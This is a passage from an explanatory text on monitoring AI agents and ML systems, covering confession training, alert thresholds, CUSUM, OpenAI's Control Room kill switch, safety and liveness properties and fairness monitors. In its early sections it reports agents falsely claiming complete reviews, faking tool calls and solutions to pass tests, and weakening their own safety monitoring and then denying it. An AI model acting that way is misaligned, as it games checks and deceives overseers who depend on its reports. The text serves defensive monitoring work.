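This test was easier than it may seem because the secret objective was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to disclose text it could still read. The result doesn't show whether it could describe an objective acquired in training, or would report it. The model also disclosed objectives it had failed to carry out, so an alert would mean that it had received a harmful instruction, not necessarily that it had done harm. Direct questions about hidden objectives worked better than questions about whether the model's behaviour had been harmful.

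In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li reported that training a model on false answers makes it give more wrong answers to questions like those in its training data. A developer would have to weigh this against the value of the admissions, or reserve the trained version for audits.

### Unrecognised errors and false reports

All of these warnings require a model to recognise its error and then report it accurately. A model that is sincerely wrong fails the first requirement. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty does little in such cases. If a customer lies about a broken kettle and the shop's agent believes the story, an honest agent will report that it followed the refund policy. Confidence scores have the same weakness, so the assertions in Kang and colleagues'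 tests could find errors that object detectors had made with high confidence.

The second requirement fails when a model misrepresents what it did. A model that misleads users in its answers may also mislead developers in its confessions. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

One reply is that rewarding the confession separately changes which behaviour gets more reward. Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking well enough to pass the tests, so faking has the higher expected reward. In the confession, however, the model can simply show how it faked the solution. If a denial would convince the judge half the time and this admission would do so more often, honesty has the higher expected reward, even though the judge is far from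 perfect.

The argument depends on how easily the judge can detect a lie or omission. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that, if its confession left this out, the judge would notice only 1% of the time. If the judge would misread an honest explanation and mark it inaccurate 5% of the time, the model would earn more by admitting only a few minor faults. Separate rewards should therefore work best for blatant cheating that is easy to prove, like the false word counts. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might answer honestly about what developers ask without volunteering problems the developers did not think of.

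Another response is to check the model's report against a log that the model does not write. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, testing 12 models on five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. Each agent had to review a set of files and report how it had reviewed them. The researchers used the record of tool calls to determine which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of those calls.

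By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs:

- 52.8% of the reports falsely claimed a complete review
- 27.5% did not disclose the gap
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports, at 59%, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Misleading reports are probably less common in everyday use, since the tasks were designed to require thorough reading and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce them.

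OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. These were ordinary final reports, not confessions, so they do not show how well a separate honesty reward would have worked.

A log is reliable for checking an agent's claim, such as "I read every file", only if the agent cannot write to or edit the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A shop whose agent handles refunds should therefore check them against the payment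 provider's records, which the agent cannot edit.

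## Thresholds, false alarms and responses

A trained detector produces a probability, and an assertion produces a severity score. Developers choose the threshold at which this number triggers an alert, and decide what should happen when it does. Both choices depend on how often the failure occurs. If the failure is rare, almost all the alerts can be false alarms, even from a monitor that does well in tests.

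### Precision when failures are rare

Suppose the shop's agent handles one million customer interactions in a year and makes a false promise in 100 of them. The detector for false promises has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the 100 false promises, along with 1% of the other 999,900 interactions, which is 9,999. Staff therefore receive 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real, a precision of 0.94%.

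Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π be the share of interactions that contain the failure, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of all interactions that are failures and trigger an alert is πr, and the share that are normal and trigger one is (1 − π)f, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the example, the precision is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%. Raising the recall to 100% would increase the precision only to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would increase it to 49%. As a rule of thumb, half of the alerts are real when the false-alarm rate equals the failure's frequency multiplied by the recall.

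An alert with a precision of 0.94% raises the chance of a false promise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. That is useful in the first stage of a cascade, but too imprecise to justify paging an engineer.

Precision measured in a test can also mislead, because the formula depends on how common the failure is. If half of the test cases contain the failure, the same detector has a precision of 99%. Developers should therefore measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate precision from how often they expect the failure in use. Precision also falls when the agent improves. If the agent makes 50 false promises a year instead of 100, precision drops to about 0.5% with the same detector.

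*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion, 66% of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while the number of intrusions would probably not grow as fast. Companies that run AI agents face the same problem if their traffic grows faster than their failures.

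He also calculated the chance that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm, which is close to 100% whatever the recall because failures are rare. In the shop's case, 989,901 of the 989,906 unflagged interactions are fine, but 99.99% of all interactions were already fine before the shop had a detector.

### What a threshold costs

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also recall. The shop's developers might find this trade-off for their million interactions:

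| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

To choose between the two thresholds, the shop needs to know what alerts and failures cost. If checking an alert costs $2 in staff time and catching a false promise saves $80, a check pays for itself when the chance of a real failure is above 2/80, or 2.5%. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 920 alerts, of which 20 (2.2%) are real, so the shop does slightly better at 0.95.

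If each false promise cost $800, for example because customers sued, the break-even point would be 0.25%, and the 920 extra alerts would be well worth checking. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would still lose money, because only 15 of the next 9,014 alerts are real (0.17%). The right threshold therefore depends on the precision of the extra alerts added at each step, which can be much lower than the average precision.

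Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate by first running the monitor on ordinary traffic without sending alerts, then checking what it flags. Confirming a very low rate takes a lot of traffic. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 normal interactions with no false alarms.

### Twenty monitors at once

Most systems have many monitors, and their false alarms add up. If 20 independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a normal interaction has a 98% chance (0.999<sup>20</sup>) of passing all of them. In a million normal interactions, about 19,800 would trigger at least one false alarm, compared with about 1,000 for a single monitor.

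Monitors are often correlated. A long and unusual message from a customer, for example, might set off several at once. Correlation concentrates false alarms on fewer interactions without changing their total, which stays at 20 per 1,000 normal interactions. If all 20 monitors always flagged the same interactions, they would flag 0.1% of normal interactions, with 20 alerts on each, and staff could handle those alerts together. Independence is close to the worst case for the share of normal interactions flagged, because that share cannot exceed the sum of the monitors' individual false alarm rates.

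Agreement between monitors is also weaker evidence when the monitors are correlated. Suppose the shop raises an alert only if at least two monitors flag the same interaction. With independent monitors, this happens by chance in about 190 of a million normal interactions. With perfectly correlated monitors, it happens in 1,000, because the second alarm adds no evidence. If each hand-designed monitor targets a different failure mode, the rule will also often miss real failures because only one monitor flags them.

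### Slow changes and the cumulative sum

Some failures develop too gradually for a threshold on a single measurement to catch them quickly. For example, a shop that uses an agent to handle refund requests might open a ticket if the agent approves more than 67% of them in a week, when staff approved 62% before the agent was released. If the agent's approval rate settles at 64%, it approves about 20 extra refunds in every 1,000 requests, but a typical week stays well below the limit.

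The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses over time. Its update formula is

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − μ − k)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is this week's measurement and μ is the baseline. The allowance, k, is the excess to ignore, and developers often set it to half the change they want to detect. The sum, S<sub>t</sub>, starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a run of good weeks can't hide a later problem. The test raises an alarm when S<sub>t</sub> exceeds a limit, h.

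To detect a rise of two percentage points, the shop sets μ = 62, k = 1 and h = 6:

| Week | Approval rate (%) | Rate − 63 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 65.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The alarm comes in week 8, although no week reached 67%. The sum was last at zero in week 2, so an engineer would first look for a change around week 3, such as a model update.

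A lower limit detects the change sooner but causes more false alarms. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points from week to week, the averages are approximately:

| Limit (h) | Time to a false alarm if nothing has changed | Delay after a rise to 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 4.5 | 280 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 6 | 1,100 weeks | 7 weeks |

A simple weekly limit would have to be set at 66.7% to give as few false alarms as the last row, and it would take about 27 weeks to detect the same rise. But the simple limit works just as well for a large, sudden jump. If the agent starts approving 90% of requests, both methods raise an alarm in the first week.

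These figures assume the weeks are independent and the baseline is correct. If the normal approval rate were really 63%, the third version of the test would raise a false alarm about every 27 weeks. Christmas returns could also trigger it, because the test, like the drift measures for inputs, detects a change without identifying its cause.

### Alert fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alert fatigue. At Meta, engineers silenced the alert for missing feature values and eventually abandoned it. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they assume that staff check every alert with equal care.

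Doctors also dismiss many software warnings about drug allergies and interactions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were probably correct, for instance because the patient had taken both drugs for years without trouble. But a doctor who dismisses most warnings can easily dismiss a valid one out of habit.

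Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms operators will tolerate, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts were false. None of the thresholds in the shop's table would meet that standard. He thought low precision would teach a security officer to ignore alarms even if there were few enough to investigate every one.

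People's tolerance for false alarms probably depends on the stakes. Most women recalled after a mammogram turn out not to have cancer, but clinics follow up every case because missing a tumour is much worse than doing an unnecessary second scan. Clinics also have staff whose job is to do this, while an engineer interrupted by an alarm at night has less reason to be patient.

One remedy is to separate urgent alerts from tickets, but a monitor's level has to match how people respond to it. If the payments engineer has reviewed a monitor's last 30 urgent alerts and acted on none of them, the monitor should open tickets instead, or the developers should fix it.

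Grouping alerts helps when one fault sets off many of them. If the payment provider goes down for an hour, the shop might get 400 alerts about promised refunds that never went out. Software can combine these into one incident because they involve the same tool and failure mode within the same hour. It should not combine alerts just because they arrive together, or an alert about a diverted refund could be missed among the 400.

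Developers can also tie alerts to effects on users. Google's guidance on alerting does this with an error budget, the number of failures that a service can have in a period and still meet its target. If the shop has a million interactions a month and tolerates failures in 0.1% of them, its budget is 1,000. Google suggests an urgent alert when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour, and a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. For the shop, these thresholds are 20 failures in an hour and 100 in three days.

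Counting failures against a budget works well for common failures that each do little harm. It would be a mistake for a diverted refund of $5,000, because the shop wants to know about the first case. The count must also include only real failures, such as refunds that the payment records show to be missing. If the shop counted everything its detector flags at a threshold of 0.50, false alarms would use up the budget ten times over.

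### Matching the response to the failure

An alert that a person reads is only one possible response. Software can also act on the alert itself:

| Response | Suitable when | Example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The error is cheap or the signal is weak | Save the trace of a low-confidence answer | Storage |
| Ask a person | The error is costly but can wait | Hold a large refund for the support lead | Staff time and a delay |
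| Block | The error is costly and refusing is safe | Reject a refund above the price paid | A valid action fails |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The task has to continue | Brake using radar alone | Worse performance for a while |
| Stop | The system is unsafe to run and safe to halt | Turn off the refund tool | All of its work stops |

The choice of response depends mainly on how much harm an error would do and how long the system has before that harm becomes irreversible. A shop can usually delay a refund for an hour while a person reviews it, but a car that may be about to hit a cyclist has no time to wait for a person's decision.

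The cost of the response also determines how much precision a monitor needs. At a threshold of 0.50, the shop's detector produces far too many alerts for staff to check at $2 each. But software could have the agent check the payment records and rewrite its reply after each alert. If each rewrite costs one cent, handling all 10,094 alerts would cost about $101. The signal would then be worth using, as long as the rewriting doesn't spoil too many good replies.

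Engineers call the switch to a simpler controller the simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the system under normal conditions. When a monitor detects a dangerous state, a simple controller takes over. The simple controller performs worse, but engineers can verify it thoroughly.

The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 8 metres before it starts to brake, and then needs another 23 metres to stop at 6 metres per second squared. An alarm about an obstacle 25 metres ahead would come too late, however accurate it is. The simple controller also should not depend on the component that failed. A controller that brakes using radar helps when the camera network has missed a pedestrian, but one that uses the network's output would miss the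 pedestrian too.

These responses limit the damage but leave the cause in place. To remove the cause, developers may have to correct the data, return to an earlier model, retrain the current one or restrict what the system can do. Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the investigating and responding. A company that adds monitors without adding staff may therefore detect more problems without resolving more of them.

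### Stopping a model at OpenAI

OpenAI combines several of these responses when it monitors its own research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors that read a model's activations check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to increasingly capable automated investigators. In August 2026, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

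This rule makes pausing the default. It suits a research job, where a needless pause wastes time and computing power but a real breach could harm people outside the company. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models use to produce their output.

Later in the year, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to carry out the decision, using a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to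 eliminate it.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitor triggers the stop. Under the August targets, the alert and human review before that could take an hour. For more dangerous behaviour, the monitor can pause the job directly, which avoids the wait but means that no person can catch a false alarm first. Neither method undoes what an agent has already done, such as copying a file to another server.

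Control Room also fails closed, meaning that it stops model output if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling the system, but an ordinary fault could halt research across the company. According to 凤凰网, the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company has separate arrangements for its public services. Failing closed would be dangerous in flight-control software, which needs a fallback that can keep the aircraft flying.

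### Judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system

Because the response matters so much, recall and the false-alarm rate don't fully determine whether a monitor makes a system better. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include its consequences. They give each outcome a safety score, R<sup>S</sup>, and a mission score, R<sup>M</sup>, for how well the system does its job. They then compare the model alone (f), the model with its monitor (f, m) and a hypothetical perfect model (f*):

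safety gain = average of R<sup>S</sup>(f, m) − R<sup>S</sup>(f)

residual hazard = average of R<sup>S</sup>(f*) − R<sup>S</sup>(f, m)

availability cost = average of R<sup>M</sup>(f) − R<sup>M</sup>(f, m)

Safety gain is the danger that a monitor removes, and residual hazard is the danger that remains. Their sum is the danger of using the model without a monitor. Availability cost is the useful work that the monitor prevents.

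Safety gain and availability cost can be converted to recall and false-alarm rate if all errors are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally disruptive. In one test, an image classifier was wrong about 32% of the time, and a monitor had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304. Dividing the safety gain by the share of wrong answers gives a recall of 57%, and dividing the availability cost by the share of right answers gives a false-alarm rate of 45%.

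The measures can differ greatly when outcomes unfold over time. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. In 53 runs, they degraded the camera images with smoke, glare, rain and other faults. The monitor checked image contrast and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly, and any alarm made the car stop.

| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
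|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in individual images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors on individual images, with few false alarms. Over whole drives, it prevented half of the accidents but cut driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended a drive and even a low rate per image stopped most drives early. The safety result rests on only about eight accidents. The loss of driving time is also somewhat artificial, because a real car could set off again after a false alarm.

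A false alarm can even reduce safety. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from an image, and a monitor rejected sites that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored where the drone landed. When the monitor rejected a safe site, the drone sometimes had to use the parachute instead.

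Combining monitors can make a system safer but less available. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applied the measures to a network that helps aircraft land by camera. The network made errors on about 20% of images. With all of its monitors running, including one for operating conditions and one for unfamiliar images, the landing system correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Whether that loss of availability is acceptable depends on what the aircraft does after a rejection. Losing the network does little harm if the pilot can land using other instruments.

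Developers can measure such effects by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor, an approach that the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used the three measures to compare monitors for a car's perception system, counting unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability. The comparison is easy in simulation, where the true position of every pedestrian is known and crashes injure no one.

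The shop could apply the same measures to refunds. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 refunds would go to the wrong account, and the monitor flags 18 of these along with 300 legitimate ones. If every diverted refund counts equally, the safety gain is 0.0018 and the residual hazard is 0.0002. If the shop permanently blocks every flagged refund, the availability cost is 0.03. If a security engineer releases the legitimate refunds within a day, and the shop values a day's delay at a tenth of a lost refund, the availability cost falls to 0.003. This requires no change to the signal or the threshold, but the engineer must have time to review all 318 flagged refunds and must judge them correctly.

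## Which failures an advance specification can and cannot detect

A detector for false promises may catch 95% of them, but it catches few or none of the refund agent's other mistakes. Developers could catch some of those by writing more monitors. Others would escape any monitor, because the record contains no evidence of them when the monitor has to decide. Failures differ in where the evidence appears, and when:

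| Evidence of the failure | Example | Can a monitor written in advance detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| In one trace | The agent refunds more than the customer paid | Yes, often immediately |
| Only across many traces | A lender approves one ethnic group less often than another | Yes, after enough cases |
| Only in a later outcome | A borrower defaults two years after approval | Yes, but late |
| None, because the record matches that of a success | The agent believes a false story about a broken kettle | No, unless developers record more |
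| In a form that nobody imagined | The agent starts promising to pay customers' bank charges | Only if another monitor happens to react |
| Lost, because the failure also disables the monitor | A log server crashes while the agent goes on issuing refunds | Only from outside the system |

### Forbidden events and missing events

If the agent refunds $60 on a $50 order, a monitor can raise an alarm at once, because no later event can change the fact that the agent overpaid. A missing event is harder to detect. If the agent announces a refund on Monday and the shop has paid nothing by Thursday, the monitor can't yet conclude that the refund failed, because the money could still arrive on Friday.

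Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this distinction precise. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates it reaches a point after which nothing can repair it:

if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σ<sub>i</sub>β ∉ P for every β

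Here σ is the execution, σ<sub>i</sub> is its first i states and β is any continuation. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning, α, is ever beyond repair:

for every α, there is some β such that αβ ∈ P

"No order receives more in refunds than the customer paid" is a safety property, so a finite trace can prove that the agent violated it. "Every promised refund eventually arrives" is a liveness property. A finite trace can't prove that it was violated, because the refund could still arrive however long the customer has waited. A finite trace also can't prove that the agent will never overpay, so a monitor that has raised no alert shows only that the agent hasn't overpaid so far.

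Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so developers can split a requirement on a single run into these two parts. For example, "the shop pays the refund, but not before the goods arrive" requires that the payment come after the goods and that it eventually happen. A monitor can check the order directly, but it can detect a missing payment only if the specification sets a deadline.

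*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that halts a program when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls do, can enforce only safety properties, because it has information about what the program has done but not about what it will do next. The paper gives the example that no such monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may lose access to a resource forever. Adding a maximum waiting time makes the rule a safety property, because a wait that exceeds the maximum is a violation that nothing can undo.

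A longer deadline raises fewer false alarms but delays the detection of missing refunds. Suppose 98% of the shop's genuine refunds arrive within three days and 99.9% within ten. A three-day deadline raises a false alarm for 2% of them. A ten-day deadline cuts this to 0.1%, but customers whose refunds have gone missing wait a week longer before anyone investigates.

Developers can sometimes avoid the deadline by changing the process. If software holds back the message "Your refund is on its way" until the payment tool confirms the refund, the requirement is only that the confirmation come before the message. The monitor can enforce that order before the customer reads anything.

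### Requirements on many traces

Some requirements do not apply to any single trace. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a service whose mean response time over all its executions must be below one second. A slow execution is acceptable if the others are fast enough, so nobody can judge it alone. They call a requirement on a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. If T is the set of traces that a system can produce, the system satisfies an ordinary property P when

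T ⊆ P

which means that every trace is acceptable by itself. A hyperproperty H is a collection of acceptable sets, and the system satisfies it when

T ∈ H

Confidentiality often cannot be checked from a single trace, because whether an agent's messages leak a secret depends on whether they would have been different if the secret had been different. Developers can instead use a stricter rule that can be checked on each trace. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the rule also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

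Unequal treatment of groups is also a hyperproperty failure. A lender's refusal of a low-income applicant looks the same whether the lender refuses everyone with that income or only members of one ethnic group. Developers can test for this by running the model twice on the same application and changing only the applicant's group. If the decisions differ, those two traces are enough to reveal the problem. However, this test misses a model that infers the group from the applicant's postcode, which stays the same in both runs. To catch that, a monitor has to compare decisions across many real applicants.

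### How many cases a fairness monitor needs

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of fairness, with a confidence interval, after every decision. The developer first has to choose a definition of fairness. In lending, demographic parity compares the approval rates of two groups, and equal opportunity compares them only among applicants who would repay. Suppose 90% of applicants in one group and 60% in another would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The approval rates then differ by 30 percentage points under demographic parity and by zero under equal opportunity.

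If the monitor has access to every relevant step, the margin of error on either side of the estimate is

ε = (b − a) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

Here t is the number of observations, δ is the accepted chance of error, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values of an observation. For demographic parity, each observation pairs one applicant from each group, and the difference lies between −1 and 1, so b − a = 2. At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 2,950 applicants from each group. If one group makes up 5% of applicants, the lender has to process about 59,000 applications to reach that number. An approximate confidence interval would need only about 770 applicants from each group, but it lacks the same guarantee.

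A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at any one moment, so a monitor that checks it after every application has many chances to raise a false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also provide wider intervals that hold at all times simultaneously.

In simulated lending and college admissions, the monitors took only 13 to 54 microseconds per update, but monitoring can require an impractical amount of data. In another lending simulation, the monitor had access to applicants' groups and the decisions but not to the system's 171 underlying states. After about 700 million steps, its estimate had almost settled, but the guaranteed interval still ran from −1 to 1. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would have taken about a trillion observations, mainly because of a very cautious assumption about how long past events influence later ones. A tighter assumption gave much narrower intervals in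 a simpler simulation, but developers of a real system may be unable to justify one.

Writing such a monitor is now easy. In *FairMon*, a monitoring tool described by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), demographic parity takes one line:

```
trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε
```

The tool raises an alarm when the probability of approval differs between one group and everyone else by more than a set threshold. Baumeister and colleagues also tried it on real decisions from a European Union database in which large platforms must explain how they moderate content. On Google Play in December 2025, software made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content, but often less than 80% of those about German content. The German figure approached 100% at weekends, which suggests that the difference was at least partly due to staffing. The monitor detected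 a difference in procedure, but the data could not show whether German speakers received better or worse decisions.

Whether a monitor detects a failure also depends on the period it covers. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that developers should monitor fairness over time because systems and their surroundings change, and they find no single method that suits every case. If a lender approves two groups at the same rate for 12 months and then approves one of them 13 percentage points less often for a month, the average gap since release is only one point. A monitor that covers just the last month would measure the full 13 points, but with a wider margin of error because it has fewer cases.

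### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some measures of fairness also depend on ground truth. One of Baumeister and colleagues' monitors checks COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It compares how often COMPAS had rated reoffenders high-risk in each group. This requires waiting two years after each assessment to find out who reoffended, so a court that assesses 500 people a month would make 12,000 assessments before the first results arrive. Detecting concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged also requires waiting for outcomes.

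Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have, so it cannot calculate equal opportunity from its own records. One solution is to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This costs money, but without it the lender may never discover that it is refusing reliable borrowers.

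### Failures that leave the same record as success

A monitor's alert can depend only on the data it receives. If honest and dishonest claims about broken kettles produce the same kinds of record in the same proportions, any rule, however sophisticated, that flags 10% of the dishonest claims will also flag 10% of the honest ones. Recall then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. If 2% of claims are dishonest, 2% of the alerts will be real, which is no better than picking claims at random.

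Developers can tell the two cases apart only by recording something that differs between them, such as the condition of the returned kettle. Sometimes the difference is already present inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) considers a network that helps aircraft land. The network can give a confident answer for a normal-looking image even when the internal features it usually relies on are missing. The paper proposes a monitor that checks for those features and discards the answer if they are absent.

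Monitoring an agent's activations cannot expose a lying customer. If an honest customer and a dishonest one send the same message, the agent performs the same calculations for both, so its activations contain no more evidence of lying than the message does.

### A ceiling on detection

Developers can calculate what share of all failures their monitors detect. If failure mode i accounts for a share f<sub>i</sub> of failures and its monitor has a recall of r<sub>i</sub>, then

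share detected = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub>

where r<sub>i</sub> is zero for any mode without a monitor. The shop's figures might look like this:

| Failure mode | Share of failures | Recall | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise of money | 40% | 95% | 38.0% |
| Wrong refund amount | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Refund before the goods arrive | 10% | 70% | 7.0% |
| Refund to the wrong account | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
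| False story from a customer | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Modes not on the list | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 72.0% |

The monitors cover 80% of failures and catch 90% of those, or 72% of the total. Perfecting every monitor would raise the total to only 80%. If the developers instead wrote new monitors for half of the uncovered failures, with the same 90% recall, the total would rise to 81%.

The share of failures caught can be much lower when failures are weighted by the harm they do. If a covered failure costs the shop 1 unit and an uncovered one costs 5, then 100 failures, 80 of them covered, cost 80 + (20 × 5) = 180 units. The monitors catch 72 of the covered failures, which account for 40% of that cost.

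Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, derive a similar ceiling for a model's accuracy. If a share B of its use occurs in conditions with too few training examples, then

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in familiar conditions + B × accuracy in the rest

A model may still give many correct answers in unfamiliar conditions, so the last term can be large. The corresponding term for missing monitors is zero.

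Developers can catch more failures by specifying the harm instead of its cause. A monitor that compares the total refunded with the total paid will catch an excessive refund whether it comes from a currency error, a duplicated request or a bug that nobody foresaw. A monitor for duplicated requests would catch only the second of these. Specifying the harm works best when the harm is easy to measure.

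### Estimating how much the list leaves out

Nobody can list the failure modes they have never met, but developers can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Suppose the shop has recorded 200 failures, and 14 modes appear in the records exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next recorded failure belongs to a new mode is

n<sub>1</sub> / N = 14 / 200 = 7%

where n<sub>1</sub> is the number of modes that have occurred once and N is the number of failures. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, developed the method for animal species and credited the central formula to Alan Turing.

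The estimate works because a record removed at random from the 200 can stand in for the next failure. The chance that this record is the only example of its mode, and so would have been new to someone who had only the other 199, is 14 in 200, or 7%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 13% if another ten modes appear twice each.

Software testers use the same idea. *STADS* (2018) treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a species and estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this estimate is useful even when testing has found no errors. The first error would be a new behaviour, so it cannot be more likely than finding a new behaviour of any kind. If 10,000 test conversations with the refund agent include no errors and 20 behaviours that occurred exactly once, the next conversation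 of the same kind has at most about a 0.2% chance of exposing an error. Real customers may behave differently from testers, so the estimate may not apply after release.

The estimate also depends on how finely developers divide the categories. In a study of wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues divided operating conditions first into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor angle, and then into 78 combinations that also included intensity. Each division of the same data left more combinations with few examples. With still finer categories, about 95% of use fell into conditions with fewer than five examples. The shop has a similar choice when it categorizes failures. If it splits false promises into refunds, store credit and replacements, it may create more modes that have occurred only once. A sensible rule is to put two failures in the same category if the same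 monitor would catch both.

More seriously, the formula assumes a random sample, and failure records are rarely random. Suppose 220 failures occurred, and the 20 missing from the records all belonged to one mode that customers and staff never noticed. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to an unrecorded mode would still be 7%, but the true chance would be about 15%. Further recording would not correct the estimate, because the hidden mode would never enter the records.

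Existing monitors can also bias the estimate by adding many examples of known failures, which makes new modes look rarer. Developers can reduce both biases by having people check a random sample of all interactions and applying the formula to the failures they find. Even then, the estimate covers only failures that the reviewers can recognise.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary inputs, outputs or traces look like and flags anything that differs enough, so it does not need a list of failures. It might flag the agent's first promise to pay bank charges because no earlier reply mentioned them. It therefore complements hand-designed signals, but it works only when failures look unusual.

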